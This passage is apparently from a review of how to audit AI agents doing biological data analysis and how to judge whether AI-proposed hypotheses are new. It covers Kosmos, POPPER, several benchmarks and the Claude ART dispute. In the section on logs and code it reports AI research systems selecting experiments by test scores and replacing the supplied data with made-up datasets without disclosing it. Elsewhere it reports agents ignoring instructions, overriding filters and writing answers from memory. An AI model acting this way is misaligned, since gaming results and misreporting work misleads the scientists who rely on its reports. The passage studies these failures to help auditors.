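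Luebbert, one of the researchers, describes how such errors can affect an outbreak investigation. In three attempts at a query for Ebola sequences from the start of the 2014 West African epidemic, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences, when the correct number was 266. The team used the sequences to estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor, which helps estimate when the outbreak began. The manually collected set gave January 2014, while one of the small sets gave 1922, an obvious error. The set of 106 gave April 2014, a plausible date that was wrong because the agent had missed the sequences from Guinea. Counting the records by country would have shown that these were missing.

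Repeating a query is a good way to catch this kind of instability, but it works less well for newer models. GPT-5.5 gave almost perfectly consistent answers across three attempts, even though about 9% of them were wrong. A better check is to run a few queries by hand and compare the results with the model's answers.

With gget virus, most of the remaining errors came from the agents' own actions. Some filtered the program's correct results again and made mistakes in the second filter. GPT-5.2-pro didn't use the program in 25 of its 360 runs, despite being instructed to. The program also can't correct a wrong date or location in the original record.

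The benchmark scored only the number of sequences, so an agent could get credit for retrieving the wrong records if the number was right. The same team built the benchmark and the tool, and treated the website's behaviour as correct in both. Anthropic and OpenAI provided computing credits, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute, where some of the researchers work. These limitations don't account for such large improvements in the weaker systems. The tool's advantage will probably shrink as models improve, and Luebbert expects that it may eventually disappear. Even then, a fixed program would be cheaper to run and easier to audit than an agent that works out a new method each time.

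### Setting an error rate in advance

A laboratory with a limited budget needs to know roughly how many of a model's predictions will fail. The model's scores do not show this directly, because an overconfident model can give a score of 0.95 to predictions that are often wrong. *Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives*, by Ding, Luo and Luo, presents a method called CPEC that chooses the score cut-off to meet a target false discovery rate, which here means the average share of a protein's predicted functions that are wrong.

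The method needs a calibration set of n enzymes that have known functions and played no part in training. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the highest acceptable false discovery rate, α, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. Ding and colleagues set δ to 10%.
2. CPEC starts with the strictest cut-off and measures the average error, R, on the calibration set.
3. If R is below α, it calculates p = exp(−2n(α − R)²). This limits how likely such a low error would be if the true rate were above α.
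4. If p is at most δ, the cut-off passes, and CPEC tries a slightly looser one.
5. It stops at the first failure and uses the loosest cut-off that passed.

With 1,000 calibration enzymes and a target error of 10%, the measured error must be about 6.6% or lower. The gap allows for the possibility that the chosen enzymes happen to give an unusually low error. With only 100 enzymes, no cut-off can pass, even if the measured error is zero.

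Ding and colleagues tested CPEC on enzymes that were less than 30% similar to any in the training set. With a target of 10% wrong predictions, it found about a quarter of the true functions, and more than 90% of its predictions were right. With a target of 50%, it found 70% of the functions, but only about 60% of its predictions were right. A laboratory can choose the target according to how many failed experiments it can accept.

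The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because a protein with no predictions counts as having zero error. Suppose CPEC makes no prediction for 80% of proteins, and half of its predictions for the rest are wrong. The average error is then 10%, which meets the target, but half of the laboratory's experiments would fail. Before relying on the method, researchers should measure the error among only the proteins that received predictions.

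The guarantee also requires that the new proteins come from the same population as the calibration set. Ding and colleagues report good results on enzymes from unfamiliar structural families, but acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken when the new proteins differ from the calibration set. The uncharacterised *E. coli* proteins would be a much harder case, because every calibration protein is an enzyme with a known EC number, whereas many of the *E. coli* proteins may have an undescribed function or not be enzymes at all. Wrong database entries are also a problem, because the calibration measures agreement with the recorded labels. If the model has learned mistakes that also appear in the calibration set, CPEC will count them as correct and set the cut-off too low.

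## Auditing an analysis run by an AI agent

An AI agent's report is harder to check than an enzyme model's output. The enzyme model gives one kind of answer, so a laboratory can measure the model's error rate on examples it already understands. The agent's report mixes calculations, citations and conclusions, which can be wrong in different ways. The agent may also have tried many analyses that it did not report. An auditor therefore has to check both the report's statements and the steps the agent took to reach them.

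### How often Kosmos's statements are right

When Mitchener and colleagues introduced Kosmos in November 2025, they asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists judged 81 of the statements (79.4%) accurate, but accuracy varied by type of statement.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
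| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |

The developers published only percentages, but these are the only counts that match them and add up to 102. The intervals show how far the true rates could plausibly be from the measured ones. They are calculated as if the statements were independent, but all 102 came from three reports that the developers chose as representative, so the real uncertainty is larger.

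To check a statement about data, the evaluator had to redo the analysis without looking at Kosmos's code. This caught an error that readers could not have detected from the report. Kosmos had reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and a type of membrane fat. The evaluator found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. The results apparently differed because Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

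Interpretations failed for a different reason. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In one case, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the cells were remodelling their membranes to cope with the cold. The evaluator doubted that such a small difference mattered and pointed out that the untreated mice fell in between.

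### How errors build up

The 57.9% figure is more generous than it looks. Evaluators had instructions to assume that the results behind an interpretation were correct, and to judge only whether the conclusion followed from them. In a real report those results can be wrong too. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

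0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 = 0.41

Longer chains of statements are less likely to be entirely correct. At the overall accuracy rate of 79.4%, five statements in a row are all correct about 32% of the time. A typical Kosmos report presents three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. On average, about five of those 25 will be wrong, and the chance that all 25 are correct is roughly 0.3%.

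A discovery can still be true when some of the report's 25 claims are wrong, because many of those claims are side remarks that the conclusion does not depend on. Errors also cluster, since one mislabelled column can make ten claims wrong, so entirely correct reports are more common than the calculation suggests. The best approach for an auditor is to work backwards from the conclusion, list the few claims it depends on, and redo the analyses behind them. At two hours each, redoing five analyses would take about ten hours.

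Asking the same agent to check its own claim is a much weaker check. For two of their discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos's data analysis agent the original data and asked it to test the claim five times, and it agreed every time. But an agent that misreads a column once may well misread it again, and here the prompt also contained the expected answer. The team's checks on other groups' datasets are better evidence.

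### Three radiation claims against random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on radiation. They recalculated each claimed effect, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes as a null model. Many genes rise and fall together, so a gene can correlate with an outcome without being specifically connected to it. A gene that Kosmos identifies should therefore correlate with the outcome more strongly than most random genes do.

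Kosmos's first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA damage response genes before irradiation would show a stronger p53 response afterwards. The p53 protein coordinates a cell's response to DNA damage. The second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly breast cancer cells turn certain groups of genes down or up after radiation. The third was that a 12-gene score would predict which prostate cancer patients relapse after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

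| Claim | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage response genes predict p53 response | Correlation −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts the genes turned down | Correlation 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts the genes turned up | Correlation 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| 12-gene score predicts relapse | Concordance 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.7% | Uncertain |

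(Concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. Guessing gives 0.5.)

The method worked well for OGT. About a third of all genes would have matched or exceeded its correlation of 0.23, which can sound like support when it appears next to a plausible account of what OGT does in a damaged cell. The other verdicts are less certain.

### Auditing the audit

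Four cell lines are too few to test the p53 claim, because no result could have reached the usual p-value threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the cell lines, and four lines can be ordered in 24 ways. Only two of these orders give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

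The data couldn't refute the claim either. Of the 24 possible orders, 18 give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. That is 75%, almost exactly the share that Nusrat and Nusrat got from 10,000 random gene sets, so their simulation result mostly reflects having only four cell lines. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a sample of four would show a negative one about a fifth of the time. The claim is untestable with these data, and Kosmos was wrong to present it as a finding. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents that run standard bioinformatics analyses, makes the related point that sensitive uses such as diagnosis require an agent that can tell when it should not proceed.

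The strength of the evidence for CDO1 depends on how Kosmos chose it. If Kosmos picked the gene from the literature before looking at the correlations, 0.39% is impressive. But 0.39% of about 20,000 genes is 78 genes, any of which would have passed the same test. Even if no gene were connected to the radiation response, about 50 of the 20,000 would reach a correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines by chance. If Kosmos scanned the genes for high correlations and then chose one with a plausible explanation, the result means very little. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the literature may have guided the choice, but they do not establish whether Kosmos made it before looking at the correlations.

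Breast cancer subtype may also confound the result. The group of genes that CDO1 is supposed to predict is especially prominent in cell lines of the basal-like subtype, so any gene whose activity differs between basal-like and other lines could show the same correlation. Testing CDO1 within each subtype would help, although with 16 lines in total, each subtype has few.

The prostate score beat 98% of random scores, but Kosmos had analysed the same patients before proposing it. If Kosmos used their outcomes to choose the genes, the comparison was biased in the score's favour. Nusrat and Nusrat instead doubted the score because 37% of random scores had a hazard ratio at least as large. A hazard ratio gives the change in risk per unit of the score, so a score that hardly varies between patients can have a very large one. Unless all the scores were on a common scale, comparing their hazard ratios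 is a poor way to judge how well they predict relapse.

A better null model repeats the agent's search as well as its final test. Here that means shuffling the relapse times many times and letting the same procedure choose its best 12 genes after each shuffle. Rerunning an agent this way can take a lot of compute. Hiding a third of the patients until the agent has finalized its score takes less. Nusrat and Nusrat agree that their reuse of Kosmos's data is a limitation and that independent data would be better.

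### Many analyses, one result

CDO1 is an example of hidden multiplicity, where an agent tries many analyses and reports only one. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 64%, and with 100 tests it is over 99%. The true figures are usually lower because tests on a single dataset overlap, but a reader who sees only the best result cannot correct for the unreported tests.

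Kosmos's study of type 2 diabetes contains a likely case. Kosmos had found a protective genetic variant that seemed to disturb the binding of 12 regulatory proteins, and it searched several databases to see whether any of them controlled the five nearby genes. It found one significant match, for the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042), though a separate entry for ATF3 gave p = 0.31. Kosmos then included ATF3 in its proposed mechanism. With 12 independent tests and no real effect, at least one p-value this low would appear about 40% of the time. Unless the p-value was already corrected for the search, ATF3 is a weak lead. Independent data supported a role for SSR1, one of the five genes, but did not concern ATF3.

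*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured how much this kind of freedom can change a conclusion. One of its four questions was whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria, Firmicutes and Bacteroidetes, affects body mass index. Every agent received the same public microbiome data and was told to analyse it rigorously. A short paragraph in the prompt also expressed belief in the effect for half the agents and scepticism for the other half. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report.

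The believers reported larger effects than the sceptics, and agents with opposing views also diverged on the other three questions. Their results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. On one question, about immigration and support for welfare, the agents reached opposing conclusions even after the team had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

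Reviewing the reported analyses did not solve the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three accepted the analysis in 31 cases. The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen model, with about as much detail as a published paper would include, and each model was defensible on its own. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher can easily afford to run dozens and keep the one with the most convenient result.

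Other studies agree that agents reach different conclusions, but not on how easily a prompt can steer them. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, none of them biological. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but asking for supporting evidence or openly encouraging them to fish for it made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor removed many of the worst analyses, but the conclusions still differed. Miao and colleagues may have found different results because their agents had to fit 100 models and look at the results along the way, so even a mild bias had many chances to affect the outcome.

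### Comparing a result with the analyses nobody reported

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have agents run many analyses and log them all. If 6 of 200 logged analyses gave an effect at least as large as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. When they applied the method to 42 human teams that had studied the immigration question, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

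A low m-value is a reason to question an analysis but doesn't prove it wrong, since the unusual analysis may be the only one that adjusted for an important confounder. The m-value also depends on which agents supply the alternative analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on one set of financial data and disagreed roughly as much as human teams had. Much of the disagreement was between different language models, which each consistently favoured particular measures. Running one model 100 times would therefore make a result look more stable than it is.

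Using several models helps, but they can all overlook the same analytic choices. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared human analysts with two agents on a social science question and found 32 analytic choices that some humans made but neither agent ever did. A biologist should add any reasonable analysis the agents missed, especially one that handles a known batch effect differently.

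The same approach can test an existing result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team and let them fill in the details the team had left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the undocumented choices had not driven its conclusion.

### What logs and code add

An auditor cannot count the analyses an agent tried without a record of them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers before. They looked for four types of failure:

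- **Choosing convenient benchmarks.** Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of cases. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, 47% of its choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not.
- **Data leakage.** Neither system trained on the test data. However, both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or made-up dataset without disclosing this in the paper.
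- **Misusing metrics.** Neither seemed to pick metrics to flatter its results, but the order in which the prompt listed the metrics affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.
- **Selecting results after the fact.** Both systems used test scores to decide which experiment to take forward.

To demonstrate the last failure, the researchers collected sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing experiments by their test scores inflates the reported score, just as choosing genes using all the samples does.

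The team then asked a language model to detect these failures in projects where the team already knew the answer. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, but the researchers had planted those errors, and real ones may be subtler.

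Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings would be correct. A newer model would probably do better, but no model can detect a discarded experiment from a paper that doesn't mention it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for research done by AI systems.

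The auditor of a biological analysis should check the logs for dropped samples, changed thresholds and abandoned methods. In Kosmos's study of heart scarring, for instance, one of the genetic methods failed because of data-handling errors. Instead of fixing it, Kosmos switched to another method, which pointed to the protein SOD2. The switch did no harm, since a separate analysis by people reached the same result. But an agent that changes method whenever the first one fails or disappoints will eventually get a positive result, whether or not the effect is real.

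### Testing a claim repeatedly with e-values

The usual protection against hidden multiplicity is to fix one analysis in advance. This suits an agent poorly, because its strength is choosing each test based on the result of the last. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that lets an agent keep testing until it has enough evidence, while limiting the rate of false positives.

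POPPER starts from a null hypothesis, such as "the gene ZAP70 does not regulate production of interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein. It then tries to reject this as follows:

1. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and a way to test it. It can see the names of the columns in the available datasets but not the data.
2. A second model checks that the proposed test is relevant.
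3. An execution agent runs the test and obtains a p-value, p.
4. The system converts p into an e-value, e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = ½, this is 1/(2√p).
5. It multiplies all the e-values so far. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false positive rate, it rejects the null hypothesis and stops. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

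With α = 10%, the product has to reach 10. Here are the four rounds for ZAP70:

| Round | Test | p | e | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does ZAP70's protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does its activity correlate with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
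| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

(The published total of 30.8 only works if the failed test counts as a p-value of 1.)

An e-value works like the payout on a bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is fair at best, so a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps reinvesting has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, no matter how they decide when to stop. Ordinary p-values don't have this protection, because an agent that keeps testing will eventually get one below 0.05. The e-value method requires the agent to count every test; leaving out round 1, for example, would double the product.

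The drawback is that each test has to be more convincing. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10 by itself. Even so, on a set of hypotheses about interleukin-2, POPPER confirmed 58% of the true ones and wrongly confirmed about 8% of the false ones. Nine computational biologists achieved similar results but took almost ten times as long.

Its main weakness is that a test may not bear on the hypothesis. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8% to 34%. Even with the check, a bad test can get through, and the test in round 2 looks like an example. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes are both active in immune cells, so tissues with more immune cells will tend to show higher expression of both. The genes would correlate across tissues even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2.

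The measured error rate probably doesn't include this kind of mistake. The team created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which also destroys any correlation caused by a confounder, as shuffling labels across hospitals does. The 8% rate therefore applies to chance findings and is weak evidence about how often confounders produce misleading ones.

The guarantee also covers only one hypothesis at a time. If a scientific assistant tests 1,000 false hypotheses with POPPER at α = 10%, up to 100 can be expected to pass. A laboratory that screens long lists needs a stricter threshold or a method that controls the share of false positives among the hypotheses that pass. Huang and colleagues leave such a method to future work.

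### How well agents analyse real biological data

Many benchmarks, including Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, give an agent a dataset and a question in a single request. A real analysis has many steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 language models on 97 multi-step tasks built from published studies, with 662 steps in total. Each step earns a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

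The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.57 and the weakest, Grok 4.3, averaged 0.43. With feedback on which answers were wrong and a chance to try again, they averaged 0.67 and 0.54. A scientist working on a new question has no answer key, so the scores without feedback better reflect real use. Newer models would probably do better.

Every model scored lower on steps that depended on its own earlier answers, as expected when errors compound from step to step. The most common failure was returning far too many or far too few results, such as a list of 900 genes when the right filter leaves 60. Some agents replaced the filters in the instructions with their own, and some wrote answers from memory without analysing the data. Invented answers like these are clearly errors, but a few of the other answers marked wrong may be defensible alternatives, because Shaked and Nagisetty took the correct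 answers from published papers.

*BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on microscope images, suggests that how professional an analysis looks is a poor guide for auditors. It scored both the agents' procedure and their final answers, and the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.29). An expert cell biologist who reviewed 20 of the runs gave the procedure between 0.74 and 0.82 out of 1 in five runs whose final answers were almost worthless.

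A laboratory can test the agent more directly by including a few questions the laboratory has already answered, preferably from unpublished work that the model cannot have memorised. If the agent miscounts the usable samples or gets the list of changed genes wrong on those questions, its new findings from the same data need to be recalculated in full before anyone designs an experiment around them.

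## Finding out whether a hypothesis is new

An analysis can pass every check in an audit and still end in a hypothesis that biologists already know. Disputes about whether an AI system has had a new idea often mix up three questions:

- Had anyone published the idea?
- Could the system have come across it, in print or elsewhere?
- Does the answer change what the idea is worth?

An idea may be published in a journal that the system could not access, or unpublished but present in a file that a researcher attached to the prompt. A new idea is also not necessarily a good one. A random pairing of a drug and a rare disease is probably new because nobody had a reason to propose it, while an old, untested idea may be well worth an experiment. Novelty matters most for giving credit, granting patents, and judging whether a system can do more than repeat what it has read.

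### The bacterial gene-transfer test

Some stretches of bacterial DNA can move from one cell to another by using parts from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that injects the DNA into a bacterium. One family of these mobile elements makes its own shells but no tails. A team that included Tiago Dias da Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how these elements had spread to so many bacterial species when a phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts. The team's experiments showed that the shells can attach to tails from phages that infect different species, and each kind of tail lets the element enter new hosts.

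Co-Scientist's main hypothesis matched this result, which the team had not yet published when it asked the system the question. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* quotes Costa as saying that the hypothesis "was a mirror of the experimental results" that had taken the team several years. According to the magazine, the team was withholding its findings because of a pending patent, so Co-Scientist could not have had access to them.

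This is fair for the final result but too strong for the idea behind it. In 2023 the same team had published a paper showing that these elements make their own shells and take only the tails from phages. According to Horizons, Co-Scientist received the team's question, introduction and list of references, which presumably included the 2023 paper. If so, the system only had to extend "they take tails from phages" to "they take tails from the phages of several species". The team's question was also a strong hint, because it was about how the elements reach many species.

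Co-Scientist still had to select this explanation over the alternatives, and a system that does so reliably would be useful. But comparing its speed with the team's several years is misleading, because much of that time presumably went into experiments that Co-Scientist did not do. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised that an AI system could combine existing information into new knowledge. She described Google's study as "more of a showcase paper" and warned that other scientists could not easily replicate such resource-intensive work without working with Google.

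A more informative test would have run the same question with and without the 2023 paper. If the right hypothesis had ranked first both times, the system would deserve more of the credit. It is too late to run this test with a current model, because the team has published its answer and the model may have been trained on it.

### Ripasudil and dry macular degeneration

Robin's best-known proposal was to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, or ROCK. The rationale for Robin's proposal was that blocking ROCK would help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina, engulf debris.

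The makers of Robin at FutureHouse said that, to their knowledge, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, and that it would have been very difficult to reach the idea without their agents. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that some critics called the idea obvious in retrospect, and others pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful.

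Most parts of the hypothesis had already been published. A 2017 review by Yamaguchi and colleagues presented ROCK as a potential drug target for diseases of the retina, including macular degeneration. It dealt largely with processes such as the growth of leaky blood vessels, which is typical of the wet form. There was a closer precedent for the engulfing mechanism. In 2021 Mao and Finnemann reported that blocking ROCK restored engulfing in retinal pigment cells that lacked a receptor they normally need for it. Their paper contains the central biological step, though it does not propose ripasudil for dry macular degeneration.

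The developers' narrow claim could therefore be true, since none of this earlier work pairs ROCK inhibitors with the dry form specifically. Their claim about difficulty is much less convincing, because a specialist who knew the 2017 review and the 2021 experiment would have needed only a small further inference to reach the same hypothesis. Ali Ghareeb of FutureHouse argues that the wet and dry forms differ in their genetic risk factors and diverge as they advance, so a proposal for one does not cover the other. But Ghareeb also notes that the two forms share early changes in the retinal pigment epithelium, the cells that Robin's proposed treatment was meant to help.

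Robin could have read both papers, because its agents search open-access literature and both appeared in open-access journals. Its developers built it to find and connect such papers, so this is not a criticism of Robin. They acknowledged that the proposal was not a "move 37", a reference to an unexpected winning move by the Go program AlphaGo.

Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, replied to the critics that people can debate how obvious the idea was, but what matters is whether it helps patients. That is a good answer about the idea's value, though only clinical trials can show whether ripasudil helps. His reply does not address whether Robin can find ideas that specialists would miss. "Obvious in retrospect" is hard to evaluate because almost any good idea looks obvious once someone has explained it. FutureHouse could have asked a dozen retina specialists to list promising drug classes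 for the dry form before showing them Robin's list. If several had named ROCK inhibitors, the critics would have been right.

### Claude and the repeated viral DNA

In the two earlier cases, researchers mostly argued about published papers. The next dispute was about whether an AI system might have learned from a scientist's private work.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in phages. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Scientists had given Claude one prompt, asking it to look for new and interesting examples in a huge database of sequences, and about 950 agents then worked for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

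| Stage of the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Clusters of similar proteins surveyed | 1.9 billion |
| Reverse transcriptases collected | More than 200,000 |
| Candidate systems | 3,500 |
| Written reports for people to read | 20 |

*AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes an AI agent that found a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase. According to the paper, the agent then compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before submitting the system as new.

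Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function and an array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that the array produces distinct short RNAs when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. So the array is active, but its purpose is unknown. The team has not shown that the enzyme works or that the system edits genes.

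Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, reports that Mestre first came across them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which are unusually large. The team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published.

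Mestre had also used Claude heavily for this research. His private account held drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that Claude could also reach parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions. He stressed that the overlap went beyond similar families of proteins, to the same genes in the same viruses. Sabah's headline refers to a "stolen" discovery, but Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he concedes that he cannot show that Claude used it. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on what he had shared.

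Anthropic denied this, saying in a statement that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. The company was also not aware of any published description of ART. In its announcement, it had acknowledged that earlier studies identified the reverse transcriptase itself, so its claim of novelty covers only the repeats and the partner gene.

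The overlap is weak evidence of a leak. Both groups were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases in phage DNA, and the repeats are visible to anyone who looks at the right stretch, so two groups working independently would likely find the same genes in the same viruses. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *New York Times* that "many of us know about these systems", which makes an independent rediscovery more plausible. Stronger evidence of a leak would be something arbitrary that only Mestre's team could have supplied, such as its nickname or one of its mistakes, but nobody has reported anything like that.

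Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude found the pattern independently. Their transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This explains how Claude could have noticed the pattern without help. The evidence cannot rule out that training influenced Claude, because the transcripts record what it did during the search, not what it had learned before. Rerunning the search with a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre's team first shared its findings would be a stronger test.

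On present evidence, independent rediscovery seems the more likely explanation, but outsiders cannot confirm it because they cannot search Claude's training data or Mestre's unpublished files. Anthropic's team posted its paper on a preprint server on October 11, but by October 16 neither side had published evidence that would settle the question.

Mestre also objects to the phrase "autonomous discovery", and this objection is stronger. He notes that people chose a narrow biological problem and that experts had already computed the dataset. Even if Claude had learned nothing from his team, he would call the work AI-assisted. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The announcement suggests less human involvement, limiting the scientists'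 role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Other biologists disagreed mainly about how valuable the finding was. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the work for Anthropic and called it "genuinely intriguing". Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, takes the middle view that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and that it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it.

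Harrington is right that the function is still unknown, but his standard would also exclude some useful work by people. Researchers noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA long before anyone knew what it was for. ART is best described as an observation that may lead to a discovery, though most strange repeats will not lead to one as important as CRISPR.

### Recombining what is already known

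*Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026) reports on a commentary about the Co-Scientist and Robin papers by Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine. He observed that the hypotheses validated so far largely recombine published facts, such as known drug mechanisms and established pathways. It is still unclear whether these systems can do more than this.

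This fits the cases well. KIRA6 was a known inhibitor of a protein that others had already explored in leukaemia, and the gene-transfer hypothesis extended the team's own paper. ART is different because the agent noticed something in raw data that its developers could not find in any paper. But it is not a validated hypothesis, since nobody yet knows what the system does.

People usually reply that recombination is useful, and they are largely right. With 2,000 drugs and 5,000 diseases, there are 10 million possible pairs, and no specialist knows the literature on more than a tiny fraction of them. Ghareeb describes Robin as a cross-disciplinary expert that combines ideas from distant fields of medicine. Recombined ideas also tend to be cheaper to pursue, because doctors already have experience with a drug like ripasudil.

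A hypothesis that recombines published findings may not be new, because other people have read the same papers. When the findings are closely related, as they were for ripasudil, someone may already have combined them, tested the hypothesis and never published the failure.

### Why a model cannot vouch for its own novelty

When a language model proposes a correct hypothesis, it may be reproducing one from its training data, a problem equivalent to data leakage. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders usually cannot tell whether this has happened, because the companies behind the major commercial models do not publish their training data. Even a searchable copy of the data might not be enough, since the same idea could appear there in different words or another language.

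Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. A model produces an idea from its training data with no record of the source. The user asks whether the idea is new, and the model replies that it searched and found nothing. The user then announces a discovery. The model's reply may be accurate about the search, but it doesn't establish that the idea is new.

To prevent this, Mossel wants anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery to publish the training code, the training data, the model and the full transcript. Few could do so now, although for its Granite models IBM has released everything except transcripts. Mossel goes too far in concluding that claims of AI reasoning are untestable without such disclosure, because models with a known training cutoff, withheld papers and data that did not exist during training can all provide evidence. Laboratories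 have little excuse for omitting the transcript, since it is the easiest item to supply.

### A procedure for checking novelty

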